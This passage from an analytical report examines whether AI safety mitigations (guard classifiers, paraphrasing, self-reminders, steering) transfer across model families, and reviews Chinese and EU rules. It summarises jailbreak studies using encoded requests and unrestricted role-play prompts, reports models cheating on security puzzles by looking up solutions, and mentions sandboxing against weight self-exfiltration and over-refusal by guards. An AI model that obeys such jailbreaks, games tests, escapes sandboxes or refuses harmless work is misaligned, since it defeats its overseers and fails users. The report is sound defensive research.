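| WildGuard | 55.7% | 66.8% | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 62.7% | 53.1% | 62.0% | 51.2% |

The two stronger classifiers did about equally well on both families. Qwen3Guard did no better on Qwen's text, and Google's ShieldGemma did worse on Gemma's, so being built from a related model gave neither an advantage. ShieldGemma flags a lot of safe text, so it may have scored higher on Qwen's text only because more of that text was harmful. A larger share of harmful text would not explain WildGuard's lower score on Qwen's reasoning.

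The 18 classifiers scored lowest on reasoning, with an average F1 score of 66.3%, compared with 70.5% on final answers and 75.8% on requests. A company's filter may therefore work less well after the company switches to a model with visible reasoning. Perhaps surprisingly, 17 of the 18 classifiers scored higher on Chinese answers than on English ones.

The best classifier for final answers, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6% of harmful answers and flagged 14.8% of safe ones. Classifiers do much worse on difficult cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels for answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, often wrongly. On a balanced set of these answers, where guessing would be right half the time, one classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

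A deployer can combine the two kinds of filter. In another version of their system, Cognetti and Krishnamachari let Qwen answer requests with middling scores and then had Jev check the answers. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 10.8% to 4.0%, but the share of harmful requests answered rose from 2.4% to 5.6%. The combined system also depends more on the model than the input filter alone does, because another model would have written different answers for Jev to check.

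### One guard around five models

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) put the same guard around five models that research a question and write a report. The guard, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, checks the user's request, the model's research plan, its sources and the finished report. It can block or rewrite the request, the plan and the report, so it does more than an ordinary classifier. It gives malicious sources the lowest score and labels them as malicious, but doesn't block them. The 828 test requests included harmless, harmful and badly formed ones.

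The table gives the share of attacks or other problems that each system handled successfully, followed by the guard's errors on plans and reports. "Missed" is the share of unsafe texts the guard passed, and "false alarms" is the share of safe texts it flagged.

| Model | Success, no guard | Success, guard | Plans missed | Plan false alarms | Reports missed | Report false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
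| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 54.0% | 10% | 17% | 41% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.4% | 61.0% | 15% | 58% | 57% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.7% | 58.1% | 13% | 33% | 48% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 32.4% | 53.7% | 10% | 17% | 61% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 47.3% | 57.4% | 11% | 16% | 45% | 6% |

The guard helped every model, whereas Zong and colleagues' safety prompt made six of 13 models less safe. The guard also reduced the largest gap between the models' success rates from 15 points to 7, because it helped most where the model had done worst. It cut unnecessary refusals from 13–16% to 6–7% on four of the models, but raised them from 4% to 6% on GPT-4o.

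The error rates are harder to interpret. Four of the five false-alarm rates for plans match multiples of one twelfth, so there may have been very few safe plans, and Gemini's 58% could mean as few as seven false alarms. The guard also missed 33% to 45% of the unsafe requests, depending on the model, although the requests were the same for all five. This may be because the guard uses a memory of earlier cases, which could have differed between runs. Some of the differences in the table may therefore be unrelated to how the models write.

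The choice of guard mattered at least as much as the choice of model. When o4-mini wrote the reports, the success rate was 53.6% with GPT-4o as the guard and 62.5% with GPT-5.

### Rewriting the request

A system can paraphrase a suspicious request before the model reads it, rather than block it. This may remove the wording that makes an attack work, but the model still has to recognise that the paraphrased request is harmful.

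Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, attacked seven models from five developers, then tried four defences on two of them, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 20 prompts per model. Ten hid a harmful request in a code or unusual spelling, and ten told the model to play a character without restrictions. For comparison with the external defences, they included a self-reminder, a system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests however they are presented. The attack success rates were:

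| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Self-reminder | 10% | 5% |
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 5% |
| Keyword filter | 35% | 25% |
| Filter for unusual text | 50% | 45% |

Paraphrasing appeared to work very well on Llama and to backfire on Mistral. Successful attacks on Mistral rose only from 10 to 12, which is well within the confidence interval for a 20-prompt test. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the models after paraphrasing, when 12 attacks succeeded on Mistral and 1 on Llama.

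The scoring is a bigger problem. An automatic judge looked for a list of refusal phrases but recognised only straight apostrophes, so it counted a refusal such as "I can't" as a successful attack if the apostrophe was curly. In the main experiment, with 250 prompts per model, this error accounted for at least 49 of the 102 successful attacks recorded against Llama-3.1-8B. Another judge, which assessed the content of the answers, put the attack success rate for Llama at 18.4% instead of 40.8%. Some of the improvement the table shows for Llama may therefore be a change in how its refusals were worded.

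Each model paraphrased its own input, so the two also received different rewritten prompts. Mistral may have preserved the attack when it rewrote the prompt, or it may have failed to recognise the harm in the new version. Niloy and Rahaman suggest that paraphrasing can remove cues that a model relies on to refuse, but they did not test this. Having one separate model rewrite the prompts for both would have helped to find the cause. In the study of camouflaged attacks, however, paraphrasing had similar effects on Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B.

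The self-reminder gave more consistent results, cutting the attack success rate by 40 points on both models. But the same judge scored it, and two models are too few to show that it transfers, especially since other safety prompts have had mixed results. Niloy and Rahaman also did not measure how often the self-reminder made the models refuse harmless requests. They tested paraphrasing on ten harmless prompts and it blocked none, but paraphrasing can distort a request without blocking it.

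## Why the same mitigation has different effects

Many of the differences between models in published tests are too small to distinguish from chance, and others come from the test itself. Some are far too large for either explanation. Researchers have proposed several causes for these larger differences, but no experiment has yet isolated one.

### Sampling error

Suppose 10 of 20 attacks succeed on a model without a mitigation and 5 of 20 succeed with it. The effect is 25 percentage points, but another 20 attacks of the same kind would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures how much the effect typically varies between such samples:

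$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{20}} \approx 0.148$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the attack success rates without and with the mitigation, and $n$ is the number of attacks in each run. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about −4 to 54 points. The mitigation could be very effective or useless. (The formula treats the two runs as separate samples. Using the same attacks in both, as most studies do, can narrow the interval.)

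Now suppose 10 of 20 attacks succeed on a second model both with and without the mitigation. It is tempting to say that the mitigation works on the first model and not on the second. But that is a claim about the difference between two effects, which contains the errors of all four measurements:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{0.148^2 + 0.158^2} \approx 0.217$$

The interval for the difference is about −17 to 67 points. A tester would need about 120 attacks in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 25 points.

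Researchers often test each effect separately and mistakenly conclude that the effects differ because only one is statistically significant. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Andrew Gelman gives the example of two identical experiments with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. The results are only about one standard error apart, but most people would call the first strong evidence and ignore the second.

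Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) shows that if a treatment has an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in another, detecting the difference takes 16 times as much data as detecting the average effect. If the effects are 40 and 0, detecting the difference takes no more data than detecting the average. A test just large enough to show that a mitigation works on average can therefore reveal a complete failure to transfer, but will usually miss a partial one.

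Liu and colleagues' reminder about malicious code easily passes this test, because its effects on Gemini-3-Pro and Seed-OSS differed by 92 points, give or take about 5.

The evidence from Zong and colleagues' safety prompt is much weaker. The best and worst results, on o4-mini and Kimi-K2, were 14.3 points apart. With 245 tasks per model, chance alone would produce a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst of 13 models, even if the prompt affected them all equally. The true chance gap is probably smaller, because this estimate treats the runs as separate samples, but the observed gap alone does not show that the models responded differently.

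In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) used their own results to estimate how much scores vary by chance. They gave 22 models 23 computer-security puzzles, and many models cheated by looking up published solutions. Each model tried every puzzle once with no instruction about cheating, once with a plain instruction not to cheat and once with a severe warning. When a model did not cheat on a puzzle under either of two conditions, its result still changed between pass and fail 18.9% of the time. The researchers conclude that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles by chance.

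A few models appeared to cheat more when told not to. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest rise, from 7 puzzles to 16 with the plain instruction. None of the rises was statistically convincing, and Gemini's was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With 22 models, a few will probably get worse by chance, so a claim that a mitigation made one of them worse needs this correction.

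Larger tests show that the same change can affect models in opposite directions. *SameFact* (2026) measured how strongly a safety fact influenced the first action of six models, and whether that influence depended on which actions were available. One change to the available actions made Qwen 13 points more sensitive to the fact (95% interval 11 to 15) and Gemma 6 points less sensitive (4 to 9). Tests of whether the effects of the changes differed between models gave p-values below $10^{-20}$. The experiment changed an interface rather than adding a mitigation, but it directly compared effects between models, which few studies of mitigations do.

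### Seeds, judges and benchmarks

Adding more prompts reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove errors that come from the training run, the judge or the choice of questions.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on harmless data and tested 150 saved versions with 440 unsafe requests. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, which control chance elements such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the same Llama model trained on the same data fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. A developer who trained one model with a safety method and one without it could easily mistake a gap of that size for the method's effect.

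The results also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models, so temperature can change how the two families compare. Repeated tests of the same model at 0.7 also gave different scores, and the scores usually varied more after fine-tuning.

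The choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion about safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and used the same judge to assess its answers to several sets of harmful questions. After fine-tuning, the model was rated much safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set drawn from BeaverTails.

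Judges can also exaggerate the effect of a mitigation. The same researchers trained a small Qwen3 model on multiple-choice questions, and it began to answer harmful questions with a single letter too. The judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, inflating the measured rate of harmful answers. That rate fell from 48.7% to 4.5% when the researchers applied SafeLoRA, which compares the weight changes from fine-tuning with those from the developer's own post-training and corrects layers where they differ too much.

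On Llama-3.1-8B, with the same training data, the rate fell from 6.5% to 1.8%. Much of the larger improvement on Qwen may come from the judge having fewer stray letters to misread, because SafeLoRA also made the answers more coherent. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on science questions with full answers, the improvement was 6 points instead of 44.

The judge's errors don't cancel out here because the mitigation changed the form of the answers, so the errors affect the runs with and without it differently. Judge errors can also create false differences between models. Niloy and Rahaman's faulty keyword judge made Llama-3.1-8B look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3-8B, but their other judge showed almost no difference.

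*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on poor measurements or on attack success rates that are not comparable. The same objection applies to comparisons of mitigations, which need attack success rates with and without the mitigation for every model.

### Little room to improve

A mitigation can't prevent behaviour that a model doesn't show. In Kouremetis and colleagues' experiment, the severe warning cut cheating attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 from 65% of puzzles to zero. Attempts by Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17%. The effects differ by 65 points, but the Qwen model could have improved by at most 17, so its lower starting rate accounts for most of the gap.

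Across all 22 models, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.8 between the rate of attempted cheating without a warning and the effect of the severe warning. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because the effect is calculated from the rates with and without the warning, and a model cannot improve by more than its starting rate. The starting rate is much more weakly correlated with the rate under the warning (about 0.26). For example, Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5 started at 52% and 57%, but with the warning Grok still tried to cheat on 43% of the puzzles and Sonnet on none.

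Nor can the starting rate explain the results of Liu and colleagues' reminder, because all ten models had plenty of room to improve.

How much the model matters also depends on the task. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) tested different ways of organising teams of AI agents. The choice of model explained 24% of the variation in safety on a recommendation task but only 5% on a medical task about sepsis. The teams were already fairly safe on the recommendation task, so there was less room for better organisation to help.

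### Obedience to system instructions

Developers use different methods to teach models to put system instructions ahead of a user's requests. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that commercial models often failed to follow this priority in tests.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, looked for differences in how 17 models process system prompts. They ran each model on the same 100 questions with and without each of 20 system prompts, and compared the activations at every layer using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

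$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

$X$ holds the activations for each token without the system prompt and $Y$ holds them with it, both after subtracting the averages. $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means the prompt left the relationships between tokens unchanged. The researchers counted a layer as changed if its average value fell below 0.95.

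On average, system prompts changed 4% of the layers in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 69% in OLMo-2-7B. Among the larger models, size mattered less than family. The share was 19% to 20% in Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion weights, but 64% in Llama-3.1-70B. It was about 45% in both Gemma 2 models. Answers also varied more between system prompts in models with more changed layers (rank correlation of 0.76).

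These differences in how models process instructions are real, but the evidence is weaker for safety instructions. In the models with up to 14 billion weights, prompts that gave the model a character to play changed half of the layers on average. Safety prompts changed only 7%, about the same as prompts with almost no content. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply. However, their 100 questions were ordinary requests, so a safety instruction had little to change. Harmful requests might produce a different result.

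CKA also measures the size of a change but not its direction. This may be why an instruction to refuse harmful requests and an instruction lifting all restrictions produced nearly identical patterns.

Deep changes don't guarantee that a model will obey a given prompt either. OLMo-2-7B changed the most, but a later OLMo model gave no misaligned answers when Africa and Holmes gave it a prompt that affected Qwen and Gemma. A direct test would be to train copies of one model to obey system instructions to different degrees and then give them all the same safety prompt.

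### Where the network represents a behaviour

Steering and some kinds of safety training act on particular layers, so they could fail on a model that represents the targeted behaviour in other layers or in another form. Evidence is mixed on whether model families differ in this way.

*Knowing without Acting* (2026) compared refusal in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 by finding which words the refusal direction corresponded to at different layers. In Llama's last layer, it corresponded to words related to legality or to the "I" that begins a typical refusal. In Qwen, it corresponded mostly to unrelated fragments, with an occasional "NO". The researchers infer that Llama has an explicit signal for refusal while Qwen spreads it over several directions, which would explain why simple steering had less effect on Qwen. But the two models also differ in many other ways.

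*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found more similarity between model families. By transplanting weights, it traced refusal in two families mainly to the MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, and found that layers 8 to 11 mattered most in both. The two studies are compatible because the first examined activations and the second examined weights, but together they do not show that refusal is in a different place in each family.

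Fine-tuning can also move a behaviour to a different layer. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), researchers tried to strengthen refusal in a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical data. They tested several combinations and settled on the original model's refusal direction, applied at the layer where they had found refusal in the fine-tuned model instead of the original layer.

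An edit that works in two models can have very different side effects in each. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), one kind of internal edit reduced compliance with harmful requests in both Llama and Gemma. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

### Settings fitted to another model

Some failures come from a mitigation's settings rather than the mitigation itself. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a defence that changes the representations at one layer. In Mistral-7B, it worked when applied halfway through the model's 32 layers. One or two layers earlier, it made the model unusable. When it was applied at later layers, the model refused few harmless requests but let more attacks succeed. *AnchorRep* suggests that the earlier change disrupts safety features while the model is still forming them.

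Function vectors, which replace the worked examples in a prompt, also had settings that suited the original model. Their developers found that GPT-J, an older model, gained little from more than ten attention heads. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed that two of GPT-J's 448 heads were nearly enough for naming capitals. A Mistral model needed at least 128 heads, so the method would have appeared to fail with the original settings.

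Better settings fixed many of the function vectors that had failed, but did little for DoLa, which is meant to make models more truthful. The researchers tried four ranges of layers and then six values of another setting for each model.

The 22 models in Kouremetis and colleagues' experiment responded very differently to the same warnings. Tuning can't explain the differences, because the researchers wrote the warnings by hand and did not adjust them to any model.

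### Training data

Developers rarely publish their training data, which makes its influence hard to study. Fraser and colleagues came close to a controlled experiment by fine-tuning a Llama model on the same questions with either human-written answers or the model's own answers. The model was much less harmful after training on its own answers, although neither dataset was meant to teach harmful behaviour. The training procedure was also the same, so the difference must come from the answers.

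The experiment shows that harmless training data can affect how much of a model's safety training survives, but not that training data explains why model families respond differently to a mitigation.

Comparisons between released models can't separate the possible causes. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) tested five downloadable models and found that the largest, Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights), was the safest and the smallest, Mistral Nemo (12 billion), was the least safe. Size could explain this, but the models also differ in training data and post-training, and the researchers do not attribute the ranking to size alone.

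### Da Silva and colleagues' search for causes

Da Silva and colleagues made the broadest search for causes in their study of steering methods on up to 36 models. They first worked out why DoLa failed. They converted the activations at each layer into next-token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. In most of the models they examined, true and false answers both had low probabilities until a late layer, where they rose together. DoLa compares late layers with early ones, but in these models the early layers contain little information about which answer is true.

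This explains why DoLa fails on these models but not why they work this way. The researchers compared the models' layer counts, attention head counts, vocabulary sizes, widths, attention types, activation functions (the formulas that a model's units apply to their inputs) and maximum text lengths. None of these differences matched the pattern of successes and failures.

The researchers also considered whether a recent change in pre-training had caused the late rise in probabilities. Many developers now add a second stage, in which the model learns more slowly from higher-quality text. The researchers tested this explanation on OLMo, at the time the only model with public weights from different points in its training. The results were much the same at the end of both stages, and the late rise had already appeared after 100 billion tokens, early in pre-training. These results don't support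 the explanation, though testing one model isn't enough to rule it out.

Gemma 2 9B was the exception. Google trained it by distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce a larger model's probabilities. Unlike in the other models, the usual reading of its early layers already gave one token a probability of almost 1. Distillation may be the reason, but one model is weak evidence, and Gemma 2 differs from the others in other ways too. Bello and colleagues successfully transferred refusal vectors between this model and the smaller Gemma 2, so the pattern does not make steering impossible.

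The researchers suggest that the amount, quality and style of the training text could also matter, because recent models learn from far more text for their size than earlier research recommended. They did not test this. Every model in the study had its own training data and methods, and the researchers lacked the resources to train models that differed in only one respect, so they did not establish a cause.

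### What an outsider can check

A company choosing a model can check some of these possible causes itself, but others depend on information that only the developer has:

| Possible cause | Who can check it before deployment | How |
|---|---|---|
| Little room to improve | Anyone who can run the model without the mitigation | Measure the harmful-behaviour rate |
| Weak obedience to system instructions | Anyone who can set the system prompt | Give the model conflicting system and user instructions |
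| Different location or form of a behaviour | Anyone with the weights | Compare activations at each layer |
| Unsuitable settings | For prompts, any user; for steering and training, anyone with the weights | Try other settings on the new model |
| Differences in training data and post-training | The developer | Examine training records or train comparison models |
| Distillation | The developer | Examine training records |

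In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) measured how well a model's activations for examples of a behaviour separate from those for examples without it. Steering tended to be stronger when the separation was better, even after they accounted for differences between layers and datasets. A developer with the weights could use this simple calculation to drop unpromising steering vectors early.

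Checks that look only at a model's answers can miss internal differences that affect how it responds to further training. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026), an altered model received the same verdict as the original in two such audits. But when both were fine-tuned on harmful data, the altered model began complying with harmful requests after fewer training steps.

Outsiders can investigate training and distillation only when a developer publishes the details. Da Silva and colleagues knew that Gemma was distilled because Google had disclosed it, and they could test the idea about a second training stage only because OLMo's developer had released weights from earlier in training.

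## What current rules and standards require

Current rules seldom require a company to show that a particular mitigation works on its own model. China's main standard for generative AI sets a pass mark for a model's answers, but its suggested tests don't measure how many dangerous requests a filter catches. The EU's Code of Practice goes furthest, because companies that sign it agree to test their mitigations on their most advanced models, but signing is voluntary. American state laws for advanced models mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and follow them.

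### Kinds of rule

A regulator that wants to stop chatbots from explaining how to make weapons could use one of three kinds of rule. A technique rule would require every provider to screen requests with a classifier, and an inspector could check compliance by looking for the classifier. An outcome rule would require that a chatbot answer no more than 1% of the dangerous requests in a specified test, but let the provider choose how to achieve this. Checking compliance would mean running the test. A process rule would require each provider to assess the risk, choose measures, justify them and keep records, and an inspector would check compliance mostly by reading documents.

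A technique rule can also include an equivalence clause. The rule then names both a measure and its objective, and a company may use a different measure that meets the same objective. The company's freedom to do so depends on what evidence the regulator accepts as showing that the substitute is as good.

A company can comply with a technique rule even if the technique makes its model less safe, as Zong and colleagues' safety prompt did on six of 13 models. Testing under an outcome rule can detect this, but it measures the residual rate, not the effect of any one mitigation. A process rule can bring the problem to light only if the process includes tests on the model itself.

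### China's standard for generative AI

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public. It contains rules of all three kinds. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

The central outcome rule requires at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers to be free of 31 listed risks. Some of these, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and the promotion of violence, also appear in safety tests elsewhere. Others include incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image and infringement of intellectual property. A model that does well on an American safety benchmark could therefore fail to meet this rule.

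The 90% requirement seems to apply to the model without any output filter. A note in the standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces directly, before any other processing. On this reading, a company has to change the model's own answers, for example through safety training or perhaps a system prompt, and can't comply by putting a filter after an unsafe model.

Another outcome rule is that the model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that plainly try to draw out illegal content, and must answer all others. Under Appendix B, which suggests ways to assess a service, the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a general-purpose model can't meet both thresholds by refusing everything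 that touches on politics.

The 5% limit could also rule out some mitigations with severe side effects, such as the internal edit that made Llama and Gemma refuse many more harmless requests.

Appendix B suggests these minimum sizes and pass marks:

| Item | Minimum size | Sample to check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% of answers free of the risks |
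| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, for each type such as text or images | None | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | None | None |

Companies should update the questions at least monthly and the keywords at least weekly.

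These samples are much larger than those in many of the experiments described above, but the pass marks do not account for chance variation. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% would still reach 90% on a sample of 1,000 about one time in six. A model whose true refusal rate is 94% on questions it should refuse would reach 95% on a sample of 300 more than a quarter of the time.

The choice of questions could matter more, since it reversed the verdict on Vishnubhotla and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model. Appendix B sets the number and subjects of the questions but not their difficulty, so a company that writes its own can make the test easier. A model could also fail every question on one risk and still pass comfortably on average, because some of the 31 risks need only 20 questions each, or 1% of a bank of 2,000.

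The standard requires companies to filter all training data before using it, but lets them choose how, whether by keywords, classifiers, manual checks or other methods. They may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". These checks measure how clean the data are but don't test whether filtering made the model safer.

Companies must also screen users' requests with keywords, classifiers or other means, and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter prohibited material. Appendix B requires inspectors to check the technical documents for a detection mechanism, but not to measure how many harmful requests it catches. Even Qwen3Guard-8B, which did badly on new prompts, could satisfy this requirement.

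The process rules concern how companies train and maintain their models. Companies must treat safety as one of the main measures of quality during training. The standard gives safety fine-tuning and repeated testing against a bank of risky questions as examples of ways to improve safety, but requires neither. Companies must also monitor the service and have a procedure for reassessing safety after important updates.

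Under the reassessment rule, a company would have to repeat its tests after an important update, which could reveal that a mitigation no longer works on the changed model. But the standard doesn't define which updates count as important. A new version from the same developer may look minor even if a mitigation affects it differently. For example, the instruction not to cheat had very different effects on Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

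### The legal force of a recommended standard

The "T" in GB/T stands for *tuijian*, Chinese for "recommended". China's Standardization Law requires companies to follow mandatory national standards but only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. A recommended standard can still become binding if a law or contract refers to it, and regulators can make it matter in practice by using it to decide whether to approve a product.

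GB/T 45654-2025 has this kind of practical force, at least on paper. Its introduction says it supports the testing, filing and registration of AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of such services to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Missing the 90% mark doesn't in itself break the law, but a company that does so may have trouble registering its service.

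Appendix B has less force than the main text because the standard labels it "for reference". The 90% rule is in the main text, but the refusal pass marks, sample sizes and keyword counts are only in the appendix. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements, given that Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a way to meet these duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers large-scale dangers that the Act calls systemic risks. Developers must always assess four of these risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large cyberattacks;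 and mass manipulation.

The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties. Small downloadable models such as Llama-3.1-8B, which researchers often use to test mitigations, needed far less computing power to train than the Act's threshold.

Measure 4.1 requires companies that sign the chapter to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. They normally define these criteria as measurable levels of dangerous capability. They must also leave a safety margin to allow for later improvements in the model, errors in the tests, and the possibility that someone bypasses or disables a mitigation. The measure does not specify how large the margin must be.

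In the hypothetical example at the start, model A depended far more on its mitigation than model B did. A company applying Measure 4.1 should therefore leave a larger margin for A, although an outcome rule with a 10% limit would treat the two models alike.

Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" mitigations that are robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning. Its examples include filtering training data, screening inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and giving access only to vetted users, but none of these is compulsory. A company could also rely on system prompts or steering if it could show that they were robust enough.

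Measure 5.1 leaves unclear how companies should prove that a mitigation works, but an appendix on testing fills much of this gap. Companies must check how far their mitigations work as planned, whether attackers can get round them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The more a company's decision to release a model depends on a particular mitigation, the more thoroughly it has to test that mitigation, so model A's developer would have more testing to do than model B's.

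The company reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company must compare the risks with mitigations in place to the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. This is close to measuring an effect as defined here, but companies may describe a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers, and the comparison can cover all their mitigations together. The report must also include the system prompt.

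Signatories also agree to give independent researchers access to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, which the researchers need to measure the mitigations' effect. The main exception is a model that the company judges to be at least as safe as a reference model it has already assessed.

The duty also includes good measurement. The chapter's definition of a rigorous test mentions adequate sample sizes, checks of statistical significance, and repeated tests with different prompts and strengths of mitigation as examples of how to show rigour. They are not fixed requirements, but a company that followed them would avoid many of the errors that make mitigations look more or less transferable than they are.

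If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety case, it must reassess the risks and update its report before releasing the change. The European Commission gives further post-training and access to new tools as examples of changes that may do this. This requirement is more specific than the Chinese rule about important updates, but the company itself first judges whether its safety case still holds.

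By contrast, the Code's measure on protecting a model's weights from theft or unauthorised release (Measure 6.2) refers to a list that pairs each security objective with a named measure. The list includes multi-factor authentication and strong passwords to prevent unauthorised access to a company's network, and sandboxes such as virtual machines to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights to another computer.

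An equivalence clause lets a company replace the named measure with another that achieves the same objective, provided it justifies the substitute in its report. The Code doesn't prescribe a test of equivalence, but it calls for independent security reviews and simulated attacks where appropriate. Most of the listed measures protect computers, buildings and staff accounts, and their effect doesn't depend much on how a particular model behaves. Sandboxes depend on it more, because a model that is better at hacking may escape a sandbox that held an earlier model.

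### Legal status and enforcement in the EU

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as voluntary but confirms that it is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not listed. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act if it covers their models, but they must show compliance in another way.

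The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

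The publicly known enforcement so far consists mainly of requests for information. The AI Office sent the first formal ones on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models received additional questions about their systemic-risk duties.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and how they had changed their safety practices in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The second question is relevant to transfer because a monitoring system that worked on an older model may miss more on a newer one.

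Enforcement still depends heavily on what developers report about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build the capacity to check these reports, including the results of model tests. The AI Office has the legal power to test models itself, but needs enough skilled staff to do so.

The Code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, regulators presume that the company complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Following the Code creates no such presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025),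 a European Parliament Research briefing updated that month.

Standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in regulated products, are also late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. Some will now apply from December 2027 and the rest from August 2028.

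The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026. It is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). Quality management is about how a company organises its work, so the standard is closer to a process rule than to a requirement to use any particular mitigation. The standards bodies are still working on the other standards and could still require particular techniques in them. Outsiders may find that work hard to follow. In November, the EU's ombudswoman called for more transparency in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

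### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish a framework describing how they identify catastrophic risks, apply mitigations, and review whether those mitigations are adequate before deploying a model. The framework must also describe how they use outside experts to assess mitigations. The law does not require any specific mitigation or set a threshold for how well mitigations must work.

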